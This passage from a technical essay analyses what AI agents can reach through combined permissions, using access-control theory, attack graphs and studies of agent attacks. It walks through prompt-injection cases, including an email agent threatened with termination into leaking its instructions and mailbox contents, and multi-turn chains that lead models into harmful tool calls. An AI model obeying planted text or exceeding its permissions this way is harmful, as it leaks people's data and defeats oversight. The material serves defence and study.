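where ∧ means "and". Spera proves that anyone can translate in either direction without changing the closures, the safe sets or the minimal unsafe sets. The resemblance between the two kinds of rules was also well known, but the equivalence is useful because a company can use existing Datalog methods instead of inventing its own. These methods can record which starting abilities led to a forbidden one, and update stored results when a tool changes instead of starting over.

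The equivalence also means that the model cannot represent a tool that makes an agent safer, such as a monitor that blocks payments, because adding a fact in this form of Datalog never removes a conclusion. To account for the monitor, an engineer would have to remove or change the rules it affects.

### Secure parts that leak when connected

Security researchers found a related failure in the 1980s when they studied secrecy. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) examined whether a system built from parts with a property such as noninterference would have that property too. Noninterference roughly means that the actions of people with access to secrets don't affect what others can observe.

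It may not, as two small programs show. The first picks a random bit *k*, shows it to the secret side, and accepts a secret bit *h* in return. It then publishes *h* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ is the exclusive-or used in the bank attack. The published bit reveals nothing about *h*, because *k* could have been 0 or 1. The second program holds a secret *m* and publishes nothing at all, so it seems safe too. But if it receives *k* and sends back *h* = *m* ⊕ *k*, the first program publishes

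(*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ *k* = *m*,

which is the secret.

The leak depends on feedback, because the first program's output determines what it receives next. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when parts are connected without feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that a range of similar properties generally still hold when one system feeds another, but not when the second also feeds the first. Agents constantly create feedback because they choose each call based on the results of earlier ones. A proof that each tool doesn't leak secrets may therefore give little assurance that an agent using several of them won't.

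One-by-one review can still work for secrecy if each part meets a stricter standard than it would need on its own. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a property called restrictiveness, which a system has whenever all its connected parts have it. McLean recommends another property, separability, as a simpler alternative.

### When no program can give the answer

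A closure starts from a fixed list of abilities. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) considers systems in which the list can grow. It describes a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. Each cell holds the rights that the user or program has over that thing. Commands change the table by adding or deleting rights and by creating or destroying users and files. For example, if Sam owns a file, a command may let him give Joe the right to read it. A command can also test for several rights at once.

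Harrison and colleagues defined a leak as a sequence of commands putting a right into a cell that lacked it. They proved that no program can correctly determine, for every system, whether a given right can leak.

The proof shows how to build a table of rights that imitates any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each user stands for one square of the tape, and the user's rights over itself record the symbol on that square. Each command carries out one kind of move, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No program can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no program can predict every leak.

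The result does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. Other researchers responded by looking for useful systems in which the question is easy. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, published such a result the same year, and it grew into the take-grant model. In the version described by Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, there are only four rules:

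- Take: if x has a "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has a "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- Create: x can create something new and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights it has.

Suppose every party can act, and p wants a right that s has over a file. Snyder's condition is that p can get it exactly when a chain of take and grant rights connects p with some party that has the right. The direction of the links does not matter, which is surprising. If s can take from p, but p has no rights over s, they can proceed as follows:

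1. p creates a new object, n, with take and grant rights over it.
2. s takes from p the grant right over n.
3. s grants n its right over the file.
4. p takes that right from n.

They use the new object as a mailbox. A computer can check for such chains in time proportional to the number of parties and links, even though the parties may create any number of new objects.

The condition assumes that everyone cooperates. People often would not, but planted text can make an agent cooperate without its owner's knowledge. Snyder's 1980 definition of theft already allowed for this. It rules out the rightful holder handing over the stolen right, but lets the holder help in other ways, because it could be "duped into participating".

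### Which assumptions make the question easy

Two assumptions make a closure quick to compute: that nothing new appears, and that an agent never loses an ability. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides, lists what happens in several cases where one of them fails. Together with the results above, this gives:

| Can new users or files appear? | Can rights be lost? | Can a program decide whether a right can leak? |
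|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes, quickly, by computing a closure |
| No | Yes | Yes, but known methods can take exponential time |
| Yes | No | Yes if each command tests one condition, but not in general if commands can test two |
| Yes | Yes | Not in general |

The effect of "and" appears again in the table's row for systems that can grow but never lose rights, where allowing two conditions per command instead of one can make an answerable question impossible to answer in general. The take-grant model is an exception to the table's last row because its four rules are too simple to imitate a Turing machine.

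The quick answer also assumes that somebody has written out the rules for each user and file. A single command that applies to any ten of 100 files could stand for trillions of rules.

Agents create branches, files and sub-agents. A company can still use a closure if it treats all the branches an agent might create as one item. This keeps the list finite but causes some false alarms. For example, suppose the release assistant could edit only branches it had created and start the pipeline only on branches that engineers had created. A rule about "a branch" would wrongly imply that the assistant could edit a branch and then start the pipeline on it. Listing the two kinds of branches separately would prevent this false alarm.

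### Abilities that do not last

The main weakness of a closure is that it assumes an agent keeps every ability it gains. In practice, tokens expire, administrators withdraw permissions, and agents delete files.

Token expiry often limits an agent less than it seems to. If the agent can renew a token at any time, it can keep its access indefinitely. Losing access also does not undo what the agent did with it. An agent that reads salary data with a ten-minute token may still have the figures in its context an hour later, when it gets permission to send email.

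Losing an ability sometimes closes a path. Suppose a bank accepts a transfer only if the request carries two tokens, and issuing either token cancels the other. An agent that can obtain each token can never use both together, but the closure ignores losses, so it contains both tokens and wrongly includes the transfer. Ignoring losses can cause false alarms like this one, but it can't make the closure miss anything the rules allow, as long as no rule requires the agent to lack an ability. A finding that the agent is safe therefore still holds, provided that the rules are complete.

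The closure can miss harm that consists of losing something. In the earlier example of the patent application, the last deletion gave the agent no new ability, and the harm was that no copy remained. An engineer can often handle this by listing the losses as facts in their own right:

{original deleted, archive deleted} → document lost

The closure then finds the danger, although it may raise a false alarm if someone restores the original in between.

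In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found a mistake in a proof by Harrison and colleagues about systems whose commands each make one change. The proof left out deletions of rights because commands can test only for rights that are present. But under Harrison and colleagues' definition, regaining a lost right counts as a leak, so a deletion can be a necessary step. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, which several textbooks had reproduced with the error.

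To account fully for losses, a program must consider the order of the agent's actions. AI researchers call this problem planning: given actions that each have conditions and can add or remove facts, find a sequence that reaches a goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete in general. Harrison and colleagues had already proved the same about leaks in systems that cannot create anything new. Programs can solve such problems with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. With 40 abilities that an agent can gain and lose, there are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible combinations, whereas a closure adds at most 40 abilities and stops.

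A company can therefore compute the closure first and turn to planning only if the closure contains something forbidden. The record of rules used to compute the closure suggests a sequence of steps, and an engineer can check each step in turn to see whether the agent would still have the abilities that step requires. If that sequence fails, another might work, so the engineer has to rule out the others before dismissing the warning.

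## Mapping what an agent can reach, hop by hop

A computer can work out a closure quickly, but only after somebody has written down which abilities combine. Security engineers record these combinations on a map called an attack graph, which a company can draw on paper for a single agent:

1. List the identities, tools, credentials and resources that the agent can use, and those that its tools use in turn.
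2. Add a link between two of them only where its meaning is exact.
3. Mark the links that work only in combination.
4. Mark each approval as enforced or by convention, and treat an approval by convention as if it were not there.
5. Name the outcomes nobody would approve.
6. Search outward from the agent, counting hops.

The links need the most care. "Has access to" is too vague, because it could mean reading a file, changing it or running it. Five more exact kinds of link do most of the work:

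| Link | Add it only if |
|---|---|
| X can invoke Y | X can start the program Y with credentials X already has |
| X can edit Y | X can change what Y executes, such as its code, commands or instructions |
| Y acts as Z | What Y does runs under the identity Z |
| X can exchange for Z | X can trade its token for one that belongs to Z, or assume Z as a role |
| X can read the secret of Z | X can read a password, key or token that works for Z |

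Following any of the last three links changes the identity, so it counts as a hop. The map also needs each identity's ordinary permissions, such as reading tickets or uploading packages, because unapproved outcomes usually depend on them.

### The release assistant's map

The invented software company has three identities to map: `release-assistant`, `ci-test` and `build-publisher`. Suppose that the test pipeline can also connect to the internet, because tests often download software libraries. The map then has four links:

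- `release-assistant` can edit the pipeline.
- `release-assistant` can invoke the pipeline.
- The pipeline acts as `ci-test`.
- `ci-test` can exchange for `build-publisher`.

The first link is the easiest to miss because the repository's settings show only that the assistant may edit branches. That permission links the assistant to the pipeline because the pipeline runs whatever commands it finds on a branch. The assistant needs both of the first two links, since it has to write the commands and get the pipeline to run them.

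The release manager's approval is a convention, as the refusal test would show, so it does not block anything on the map. The company names two outcomes that nobody would approve: customers receive software the release manager has not approved, and the text of customers' tickets leaves the company.

The search starts with the assistant's own permissions. The assistant can both edit and start the pipeline, so the combined condition holds and the search moves to `ci-test`. It then follows the token exchange to `build-publisher` and stops because there are no further links.

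| Distance | Identity | What the assistant can bring about | Unapproved outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | `release-assistant` | Read tickets, edit any branch except the main one, start the pipeline | None |
| One hop | `ci-test` | Run any command in the pipeline, connect to the internet, obtain a `build-publisher` token | Ticket text leaves the company |
| Two hops | `build-publisher` | Upload packages to customers | Customers receive unapproved software |

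The leak combines the assistant's own permissions with permissions one hop away. The assistant reads tickets and copies their text into a file on a branch, and the test commands then send that file to an outside server. Searching each identity separately would miss this, because `release-assistant` cannot connect to the internet and `ci-test` cannot read tickets.

Engineers can also search backward from an outcome. Jha, Sheyner and Wing note in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that a backward search never explores weaknesses irrelevant to the goal. Here the search would start with who can upload packages and end with everyone who can edit a branch. That group includes the company's engineers, and it would include a documentation agent if someone later gave one permission to edit branches.

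### Removing one link at a time

With the map drawn, the company can remove a link, search again and see whether the assistant can still publish.

| Change | Does it block unapproved publishing? | Legitimate work it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the assistant from reading tickets | No | The assistant cannot learn about bugs from customers |
| Stop it from editing branches | Yes | It cannot submit fixes |
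| Take the test commands from the main branch | Only if the pipeline also stops running the branch's own code as `ci-test` | Engineers cannot change the commands along with the code |
| Stop it from starting the pipeline | No, because engineers can start it on the same branch | It cannot test its fixes |
| Run its branches under a new identity with no right to exchange tokens | Yes | Tests that need other rights of `ci-test` fail until somebody grants them |
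| Take away `ci-test`'s right to exchange tokens | Yes | Releases need a separate job |
| Take away `build-publisher`'s right to upload | Yes | The company cannot publish this way at all |
| Make the registry refuse uploads without the manager's approval | Yes | Releases wait for the manager |

Stopping the assistant from reading tickets would remove the easiest way for an outsider to plant instructions, which might well make an attack less likely. But the assistant's reach would stay the same, and a hurried engineer could still steer it into publishing.

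Locking the test commands is not enough to remove the link, because the pipeline builds the branch and runs its tests, and tests are programs too. Even if the only command were "run all the tests", the assistant could write a test that exchanges the token and uploads a package. To remove the link, the company has to prevent anything the assistant wrote from accessing `ci-test`'s token, which takes more work than locking one file.

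Taking away the assistant's right to start the pipeline fails for a different reason. Somebody has to test its fixes, and when an engineer does so, the pipeline still runs the assistant's commands as `ci-test`. If the assistant's branches get a new identity, the pipeline must choose that identity by who wrote the branch, because an engineer may start the run.

For publishing alone, the separate release job is probably the best choice, as long as it handles only reviewed code. Setting this up takes some one-time work, and afterwards the assistant and the engineers can write and test code as before.

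However, that change doesn't stop tickets from leaving through a test run's internet connection. If the company closed only that connection, the assistant could still put ticket text into a package and upload it. The company has to close both routes, which it could do by giving the assistant's branches a single new identity that can't exchange tokens or connect to the internet. It would then need to keep copies of the necessary libraries on its own network.

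### How engineers automated the maps

In the 1990s and early 2000s, security teams drew attack graphs by hand. Jha and colleagues describe diagrams on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards and consider drawing by hand impractical for graphs with more than a hundred points.

In 2002 Oleg Sheyner and others published a way to generate the graphs automatically. They described each attack step by what it requires and what it changes. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can get into, then found every sequence of steps that led an intruder to the goal. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint the paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

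One of their four kinds of attack step was a remote login between two computers that trusted each other. They noted that regular users do this legitimately all the time, but included it because an intruder could do it too. Nearly all the steps in an agent's execution path are likewise legitimate actions that an intruder could use.

The method became much slower as the example grew. The program took about five seconds on the original example, which had two target computers. After the researchers added two more computers and four more kinds of attack, it took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 links. The search took only five minutes of the two hours, and drawing up the graph took the rest.

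*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) made the analysis much faster by assuming that gaining a privilege never prevents an attacker from doing something else. The program could therefore derive each fact once and keep it, as in a closure, instead of following every order of events. It analyzed an artificial network of 1,000 computers in under four seconds and one of 2,000 in about 16 seconds.

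MulVAL's rules are in Datalog. One of them says that an attacker who can change a user's files can gain that user's rights, because the user may later run a program the attacker has altered. A similar rule for the release assistant's company would be:

```prolog
controls(X, Identity) :-
    canEdit(X, Program),
    canInvoke(X, Program),
    actsAs(Program, Identity).
```

This rule means that X controls an identity if X can edit what a program runs, X can start that program, and the program acts as that identity. The symbol `:-` means "if", each comma means "and", and the capitalized words stand for anything that fits. Given the facts about the pipeline, a Datalog program would derive that the assistant controls `ci-test`.

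MulVAL's own rule has no counterpart to the `canInvoke` line, because it assumes that the user will eventually run the altered program. That would be the safer assumption for the pipeline too, since engineers start it every day. MulVAL's rule also applies only to someone listed as malicious. A map of an agent's reach should omit that condition, because an agent can take a harmful path with no attacker present.

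Ou and colleagues also tried MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known bugs, but MulVAL's analysis showed that only one, in an image-handling library, let an outsider reach the users' files. The administrators fixed that one. The other three required a local account, which only trusted users had, so the administrators could meet their security goals without restarting machines that had been running for months.

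Later tools concentrated on identities. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, studied what they called identity snowball attacks at an organization with several hundred thousand users and computers. An attacker takes over one computer, uses the accounts of the people logged in there to take over others, and repeats the process. Every link in their graph meant "can control", and they used only four kinds:

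- A computer can control the account of anyone logged in to it.
- An account can control whatever its security groups can.
- An account can control a computer that it administers.
- A group can control a computer that it administers.

At this organization, an attacker who started from almost any computer could take over many others. Heat-ray proposed links to remove, and the researchers judged the proposals by guidelines they had developed with the administrators. The resulting changes cut by 96% the number of computers from which an attacker could start a large-scale attack.

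BloodHound followed in 2016. According to SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025), it initially covered only Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers on a company's network. SpecterOps distinguishes its attack graphs from access graphs, which record who may use what. An attack graph also includes the identities that someone can take over by controlling a resource, such as a workstation where a colleague is logged in. SpecterOps reports finding networks where every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody had noticed because the users never used those rights.

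### Attack graphs for agents

In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to multi-agent applications. They added facts that specify which agent receives the user's input, which tools each agent has, how the agents communicate, and which agents interact with the outside world. Other facts specify the language model behind each agent, the attacks that work on that model, and any missing safeguards. To supply the attack information, they started a database of language model vulnerabilities, with 44 records covering 37 model versions.

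The first of the two applications used to test ATAG was a trip planner in which one agent extracts the details of a request, another researches the destination, and a third writes the itinerary. An attacker slips an instruction into the request telling the planner to favor a certain blog. The research agent visits the blog and finds hidden text recommending a particular place, and the third agent adds that place to the itinerary. ATAG's graph has one step for each agent.

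The second application sorts and answers email. The attacker sends a message that threatens the sorting agent with termination and tells it to include its own instructions in its output. The drafting agent passes those instructions on in its reply. The attacker now knows how the application works and sends a second message requesting a list of recent emails with subjects such as "Confidential". Using only the permissions it needs for its ordinary work, the drafting agent searches the mailbox and sends back the sender, subject and opening words of each.

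Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated, but they wrote the rules for these attack scenarios themselves. So the case studies show that Datalog rules can express such attacks, but not that ATAG would find a path its users had not thought of. Both applications were small, and every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Modeling an application is also only partly automated, and they leave larger systems to future work.

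ATAG has a more basic limitation for mapping reach. Its rules require the model to have a known weakness, and many also require a safeguard such as input filtering to be missing. Recording that a filter is present can therefore remove a path from the graph even though every permission is unchanged. Prompt injection may never be fully fixable, so it is safer to assume that planted text can always steer the agent. ATAG's facts also don't record which identity a tool runs under, so it would need more facts and rules to find the release assistant's second hop.

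BloodHound comes closer to this procedure because it mainly maps identities. In July 2026 SpecterOps announced an extension for agents in Microsoft's Entra. Its most important link, `AZAgent_ActsAs`, connects an agent to the identity it uses when it contacts another system. If an agent signs in with its maker's stored credentials, the graph can show a path from a user who is only allowed to talk to the agent to everything the maker can open.

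The same link shows when an agent that requires no login can reach private data through its maker's identity. Shamir calls this an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". The company can break the path by requiring a login or by replacing the maker's credentials. A login would defeat the purpose of an agent that answers questions from the public, so the company would do better to give that agent an identity that can open only public documents.

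SpecterOps announced the extension while it was still in preview (Kohler, 2026, *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*). Kohler also describes a new extension for AWS, with an example much like the release assistant's. In that example, a development account's build pipeline has no rights over production, but it can rewrite a function whose role is more powerful than its own. Through that role, the pipeline can assume another role, used for deployments in a second account, and reach production, even though no single policy gives it this access.

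Both posts promote products that SpecterOps sells. They explain in some detail what the links mean but give no error rates, so a buyer cannot tell from them how often BloodHound shows a path that does not work or misses one that does.

### Missing links and false links

A map can include links that do not work in practice or omit links that do. False links waste engineers' time and, if there are many, lead people to ignore the map. Missing links are more dangerous because they can make an unsafe agent look safe.

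SpecterOps designed BloodHound to avoid false links, so it adds an `AZAgent_ActsAs` link only after confirming that the agent does not use the caller's own identity. It omits several other relationships because it cannot yet collect them reliably, including who shares a stored connection and who has permission only to run a workflow. Each path it shows is therefore likely to be real, which suits a tool that helps companies decide what to repair first. But if BloodHound finds no path from a public agent to the payroll system, there may still be one through a shared connection.

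In Heat-ray, Dunagan and colleagues take the opposite approach to logins. They assume that anyone who logged in to a computer even once during the week of observation will keep logging in to it, though some people may never return. This adds some false links to the graph, but it means that a change that reduces the danger in the graph also reduces it in reality. A company can treat an agent's temporary permissions the same way, by assuming that the agent can get them again.

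A map can also contain both errors at once. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, built MulVAL graphs automatically for 54 web hacking exercises. They used scanners to collect the facts and language models to help write the rules. Every graph contained a path to the intruder's goal, which looks like complete success. They then compared the paths with the vulnerabilities that each exercise required:

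| Did the paths include the required vulnerabilities? | Exercises |
|---|---|
| All of them | 28 |
| Some of them | 2 |
| None of them | 24 |

So in 24 exercises, the graph correctly showed that an intruder could get in but left out the intended route. On average, 83.9% of the paths in a graph involved none of the required vulnerabilities. Stevanovic and Wachter note that some of these may have been real alternatives, so not all of them were necessarily false. The exercises involved flaws in websites, not agents' permissions. Even so, a company that built its map automatically and closed the paths it found could easily leave a real one open.

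A company can avoid choosing between the two errors by marking each link as confirmed or unknown and running the search twice. The first search follows only confirmed links, and any unapproved outcome it reaches needs a repair. The second follows unknown links too. If an outcome appears only in the second search, an engineer can check the unknown links on that path, often by trying the action on a copy of the system. If an outcome appears in neither, the company has some reason to think the agent cannot reach it. But both searches miss any link that nobody thought to put on the map. Whoever drew the release assistant's map, for example, could have overlooked that tests are programs.

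Maps also go out of date. Heat-ray's data on who administered each computer came from periodic scans, so it could miss a recent change. An agent's reach may change more often, for example when somebody installs a skill or connects another MCP server. The company should repeat the search after any such change, and when somebody changes the rights of an identity further along a path. If an administrator gave `build-publisher` access to the customer database, the assistant's reach would grow without any change to the assistant.

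### What a map leaves out about an agent's choices

A map shows what an agent can bring about, but not whether it will. The release assistant's map is the same whether the assistant publishes by accident once a week or never. The map would also stay the same if the company switched to a more careful model or rewrote the assistant's instructions.

Researchers have tried to add likelihoods to attack graphs. In one of Sheyner's examples, an alarm system could detect only one step of an intruder's best route and caught it 80% of the time, so the intruder had a 20% chance of staying undetected. Adding a second detector on the connection between the two target computers lowered this chance to 2.5%. Putting a detector on the second computer instead lowered it only to 16%. Such comparisons can help a company decide where to spend money, but the researchers said they had assigned the detection rates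 arbitrarily.

For agents, even measured rates are hard to combine. ATAG scores a path partly by multiplying the success rates of the attacks along it. If a path requires three agents to follow planted text, and each does so 60% of the time, the product is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

This answer is right only if the three agents fail independently. If they run on the same model, a text that steers one may well steer the others, and the true figure could be as high as 0.6.

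Likelihoods are still useful for deciding which of two open paths to close first. But a low likelihood is a poor reason to leave a path open, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until it works, and an agent that runs thousands of times a day will sometimes do unlikely things.

The map also leaves out what each call contains and how often it is made. It shows that the assistant could put ticket text on a branch, but not whether a particular branch contains ticket text or just an ordinary fix. Twelve $45 credits look the same on the map as one.

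### Choke points and the fewest cuts

A choke point is a place on the map that many paths to unapproved outcomes go through. Heat-ray estimated the benefit of removing a link by counting the shortest paths that crossed it. In the release assistant's case, all these paths go through the point where the pipeline runs the assistant's code as `ci-test`, so one new identity for those runs can close both the leak and the route to publishing.

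If a map has no single choke point, the company may want to know the fewest links it could cut to block the outcome. A computer can find these links quickly in a plain graph, where each link works on its own and engineers can cut it separately. In such a graph, the minimum number of cuts that separate an agent from an outcome equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link. If the assistant had three separate routes to the registry, for example, the company would have to make at least three cuts.

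A single permission can account for many links. Permission to edit branches, for example, may account for dozens, one for each agent and pipeline, and withdrawing it removes them all. In the attack graphs that Jha and colleagues studied, one kind of attack step could likewise label many links, and preventing that kind of step removed all of them. Each path can then be treated as a set of kinds of step, and the defender has to choose which kinds to prevent so that every path loses at least one.

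Finding the smallest such choice is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Conditions that work only in combination can lead to the same problem, because each minimal unsafe set of abilities must lose at least one member, and the same ability may belong to many sets.

The obvious shortcut is to start with the change that closes the most paths and then repeat. Suppose a company has found six paths from its agents to publishing and could make three changes:

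| Change | Paths it closes |
|---|---|
| Stop agents from editing branches | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Take the right to publish away from test runs | 1, 2, 3 |
| Remove a publishing key from shared storage | 4, 5, 6 |

The shortcut starts with the ban on editing branches, which closes four of the six paths. Closing the other two, paths 3 and 6, takes both of the remaining changes, so the shortcut uses three changes in total. Those last two changes alone would have closed all six paths and let the agents keep editing branches.

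Jha and colleagues proved a limit on how badly this shortcut can do. If no change closes more than *d* paths, it needs at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*

times the smallest possible number of changes. Here *d* is 4, so the limit is about 2.08 times the minimum of two, or four changes. The company can often improve the result by undoing each change in turn and searching again. In this example, it would find that it can lift the ban on editing branches without reopening any path.

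The problem is easier in practice than in theory. Jha and colleagues showed that checking whether a given set of changes is enough takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A company with 20 possible changes has about a million combinations, and a computer can check them all if the graph is small. An organization with thousands of agents would need the shortcut.

Minimizing the number of changes may also be the wrong goal, since one change can be a greater burden than five others together. Heat-ray estimated the burden of each change from administrators' decisions. If an administrator refused to remove a link, the program assumed that the burden of removing it outweighed the benefit, and adjusted its estimates for similar links. Over several rounds, administrators were supposed to accept more of its proposals.

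Some of the easiest changes let the work continue under an identity with fewer permissions. Dunagan and colleagues found powerful accounts that logged in to large numbers of computers to run maintenance scripts. An attacker who controlled any one of those computers could use the account to take over all the others. The scripts still had to run, so the researchers proposed that the powerful account create a temporary account on each computer, with rights only on that computer, and delete it afterwards. Changing one existing script this way took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

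## How common dangerous combinations are, and how often agents carry them out

The release assistant's map covers one agent at one invented company. Researchers have also counted dangerous combinations in public collections of tools and tested how often agents carry them out. The counts, like the map, show what an agent with certain tools could do, while the tests show how often a particular model did it, usually while someone was trying to make it happen.

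### Tools that could take part in a theft

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched public MCP servers for tools that could carry out a stage of a data theft. The three stages, which match the lethal trifecta, are bringing in text with the attacker's instructions, reading private data, and sending that data out.

Their sample had 1,360 servers, with 12,230 tools in total. A language model read the tools' descriptions, and after a manual check 5,666 tools seemed able to serve at least one stage. The researchers then tried these tools in the coding assistant Cursor, and three reviewers checked the results. This confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2% of all servers). About 30% of the servers required outside accounts that the researchers could not easily get, so the true figures are probably higher.

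The 27.2% therefore counts every server with a tool that could serve at least one stage, including servers that only fetch web pages. Just two servers covered all three stages by themselves.

Several servers can cover the stages together, and the chance that they do rises quickly with the number of servers. Based on the published counts, four servers picked at random from the sample would cover the stages about 2% of the time, and ten would about 21% of the time. The chance is probably higher for real users, because they choose servers that are useful, and useful servers often read files, fetch pages or send messages.

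Zhao and colleagues also built ten complete chains from popular tools and tried each ten times, after configuring Cursor to run tools without asking. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers think these tools had too little in common for the model to use them together naturally.

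They then tried one chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, on several models. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same tools, leaked the file in 53 of 75.

### Pairs of skills that pass inspection separately

A skill is an installable package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent new abilities. Marketplaces usually inspect skills one at a time, which Spera's theorem shows can miss dangerous combinations. Wang, Qian and colleagues estimated how often this happens on ClawHub, a public marketplace, in *When Safe Skills Collide* (June 2026).

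Their scanner, SkillReact, searches a skill's code and instructions for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. It then looks for ten forbidden patterns. One of them is the ability to read files together with the ability to send data out. Of 1,520 skills, 651 matched no pattern by themselves. These can form

651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs,

and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25%, because the two skills matched a pattern together.

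Many of these flags are false alarms. For example, the scanner may label a skill as handling credentials because its description contains the words "no API keys needed". The flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches, since a pair can match several patterns, and the researchers checked a sample of 200. Two language models assessed each sampled match, and a person made the final decision.

| Figure | What it measures |
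|---|---|
| 22.25% | The share of pairs that the scanner flagged |
| 18.2% | The estimated share of matches that a person would judge to be real risks |
| 4.05% | The estimated share of all pairs that are really risky |

The last figure is the product of the other two. It assumes that flagged pairs are real as often as single matches are, which nobody has checked.

The 18.2% estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The estimate for the most common pattern, reading files and sending data out, depends on 20 sampled matches, of which two were real. One person made all the decisions after seeing the models' answers, and never overruled them on the 159 matches where they agreed.

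Even a perfect version of this estimate would cover only the risks that inspecting skills one by one misses. The count excludes every pair that includes one of the other 869 skills, which the scanner flagged individually. Such pairs make up more than four fifths of all possible pairs. Users may well install flagged skills anyway, since a useful skill often has to read a file and contact a website. Coding agents can usually do both before anyone installs a skill. So 4% is probably far too low as an estimate of how often an agent has a dangerous combination of abilities.

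### Leading an agent through a chain

Li and colleagues, whose patent application disappeared along with the ZIP files, report some of the highest success rates for getting agents to complete a harmful chain. Their method, STAC, builds and runs each attack automatically:

1. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful.
2. It runs the calls in a simulated workplace or bank and repairs any that fail.
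3. Another model writes user requests that would lead to the earlier calls. These requests and the results become the history of a conversation.
4. An attacking model continues the conversation, with up to three attempts to get the agent to make the last call.
5. A judge, also a language model, decides whether the agent fully achieved the harmful goal.

Across 483 cases and eight models, the attack success rate averaged 91.2%. It ranged from 77.8% for Magistral Small to 95.0% for GPT-4.1 mini.

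Li and colleagues gave the agent an invented history in which it had already made the earlier calls, then measured whether it would take the last step. They argue that a real attacker could also fabricate a history, for example by taking over an account. The earlier requests look harmless, so most agents would probably have agreed to them. But 91.2% is not the rate at which agents complete such chains from the beginning, and the researchers leave that test to future work.

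In 390 of the cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, and a single request for the harmful goal, without the earlier turns, succeeded 72.8% of the time. In most cases, the attacker didn't need the earlier turns. The 22-point difference also overstates their effect, because the single request had only one attempt. Across all 483 cases, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 87.4% on the first attempt to 93.4% by the third, so repeated attempts may explain about a quarter of the difference.

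The attacker in these simulations also knew every tool and all the data. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-4.1 with a real file server and web browser, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. On 32 tasks, attacks with a chain prepared in advance succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for attacks that the model improvised. The 12.5% is four of 32 tasks, but 35.5% matches 11 of 31, so one task may be missing from that count. Preparation seems to help, but a difference of seven tasks is weak evidence of how much.

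Li and colleagues also tried to protect the agent with instructions in its prompt. Telling the agent to weigh harms against benefits before every call worked best on the first attempt, lowering GPT-4.1's rate from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third attempt, the rate had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% for an agent without the instruction. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks were more effective by that point, with a rate of 78.1%.

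Attackers who had seen the exact wording of a defense did 7 to 10 points worse than those who had not. They argued with the defense, which alerted the agent. In the ordinary attack, the conversation led naturally to the last step. None of these tests covered controls outside the prompt, which an attacker cannot get past by persuasion in the same way.

GPT-4.1 planned the chains, attacked the agents and judged the results. The agents' tool calls actually ran in the simulation, which limits how far a lenient judge could inflate the rates, but the researchers did not have people or another company's model check its judgments.

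### Newer models under the same kind of attack

The models in the STAC test all date from 2024 or 2025. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models with an extended version of the method, in which the attacker has up to 20 turns and rewords its requests when progress stalls. It compared this attacker with one who tries to persuade the agent to do the whole harmful task and one who plants an extra, harmful task in material the agent reads.

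| Model | Chain of harmless-looking requests | Persuasion | Planted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 59.8% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 46.2% | 43.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 78.1% | 93.1% |

Splitting up the task evidently helps the attacker. GPT-5.1 carried out nearly all of the harmful tasks that arrived as a chain, though Jiang and colleagues had confirmed that it consistently refused them when it received them whole. The table exaggerates the advantage of splitting over persuasion, however, because the persuading attacker had only seven turns, while a successful chain against Qwen-3 took 8.5 on average. GPT-5.1 also planned the attacks and judged them while they ran, so this test has some of the same weaknesses as STAC.

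Simple defenses helped more here, but many chains still succeeded. A safety reminder in the prompt reduced the success rate of chains against GPT-5.1 to 75.7%, and a classifier that screened the attacker's messages reduced it to 48.6%. For Claude, the rates were 57.9% with the reminder and 46.7% with the classifier.

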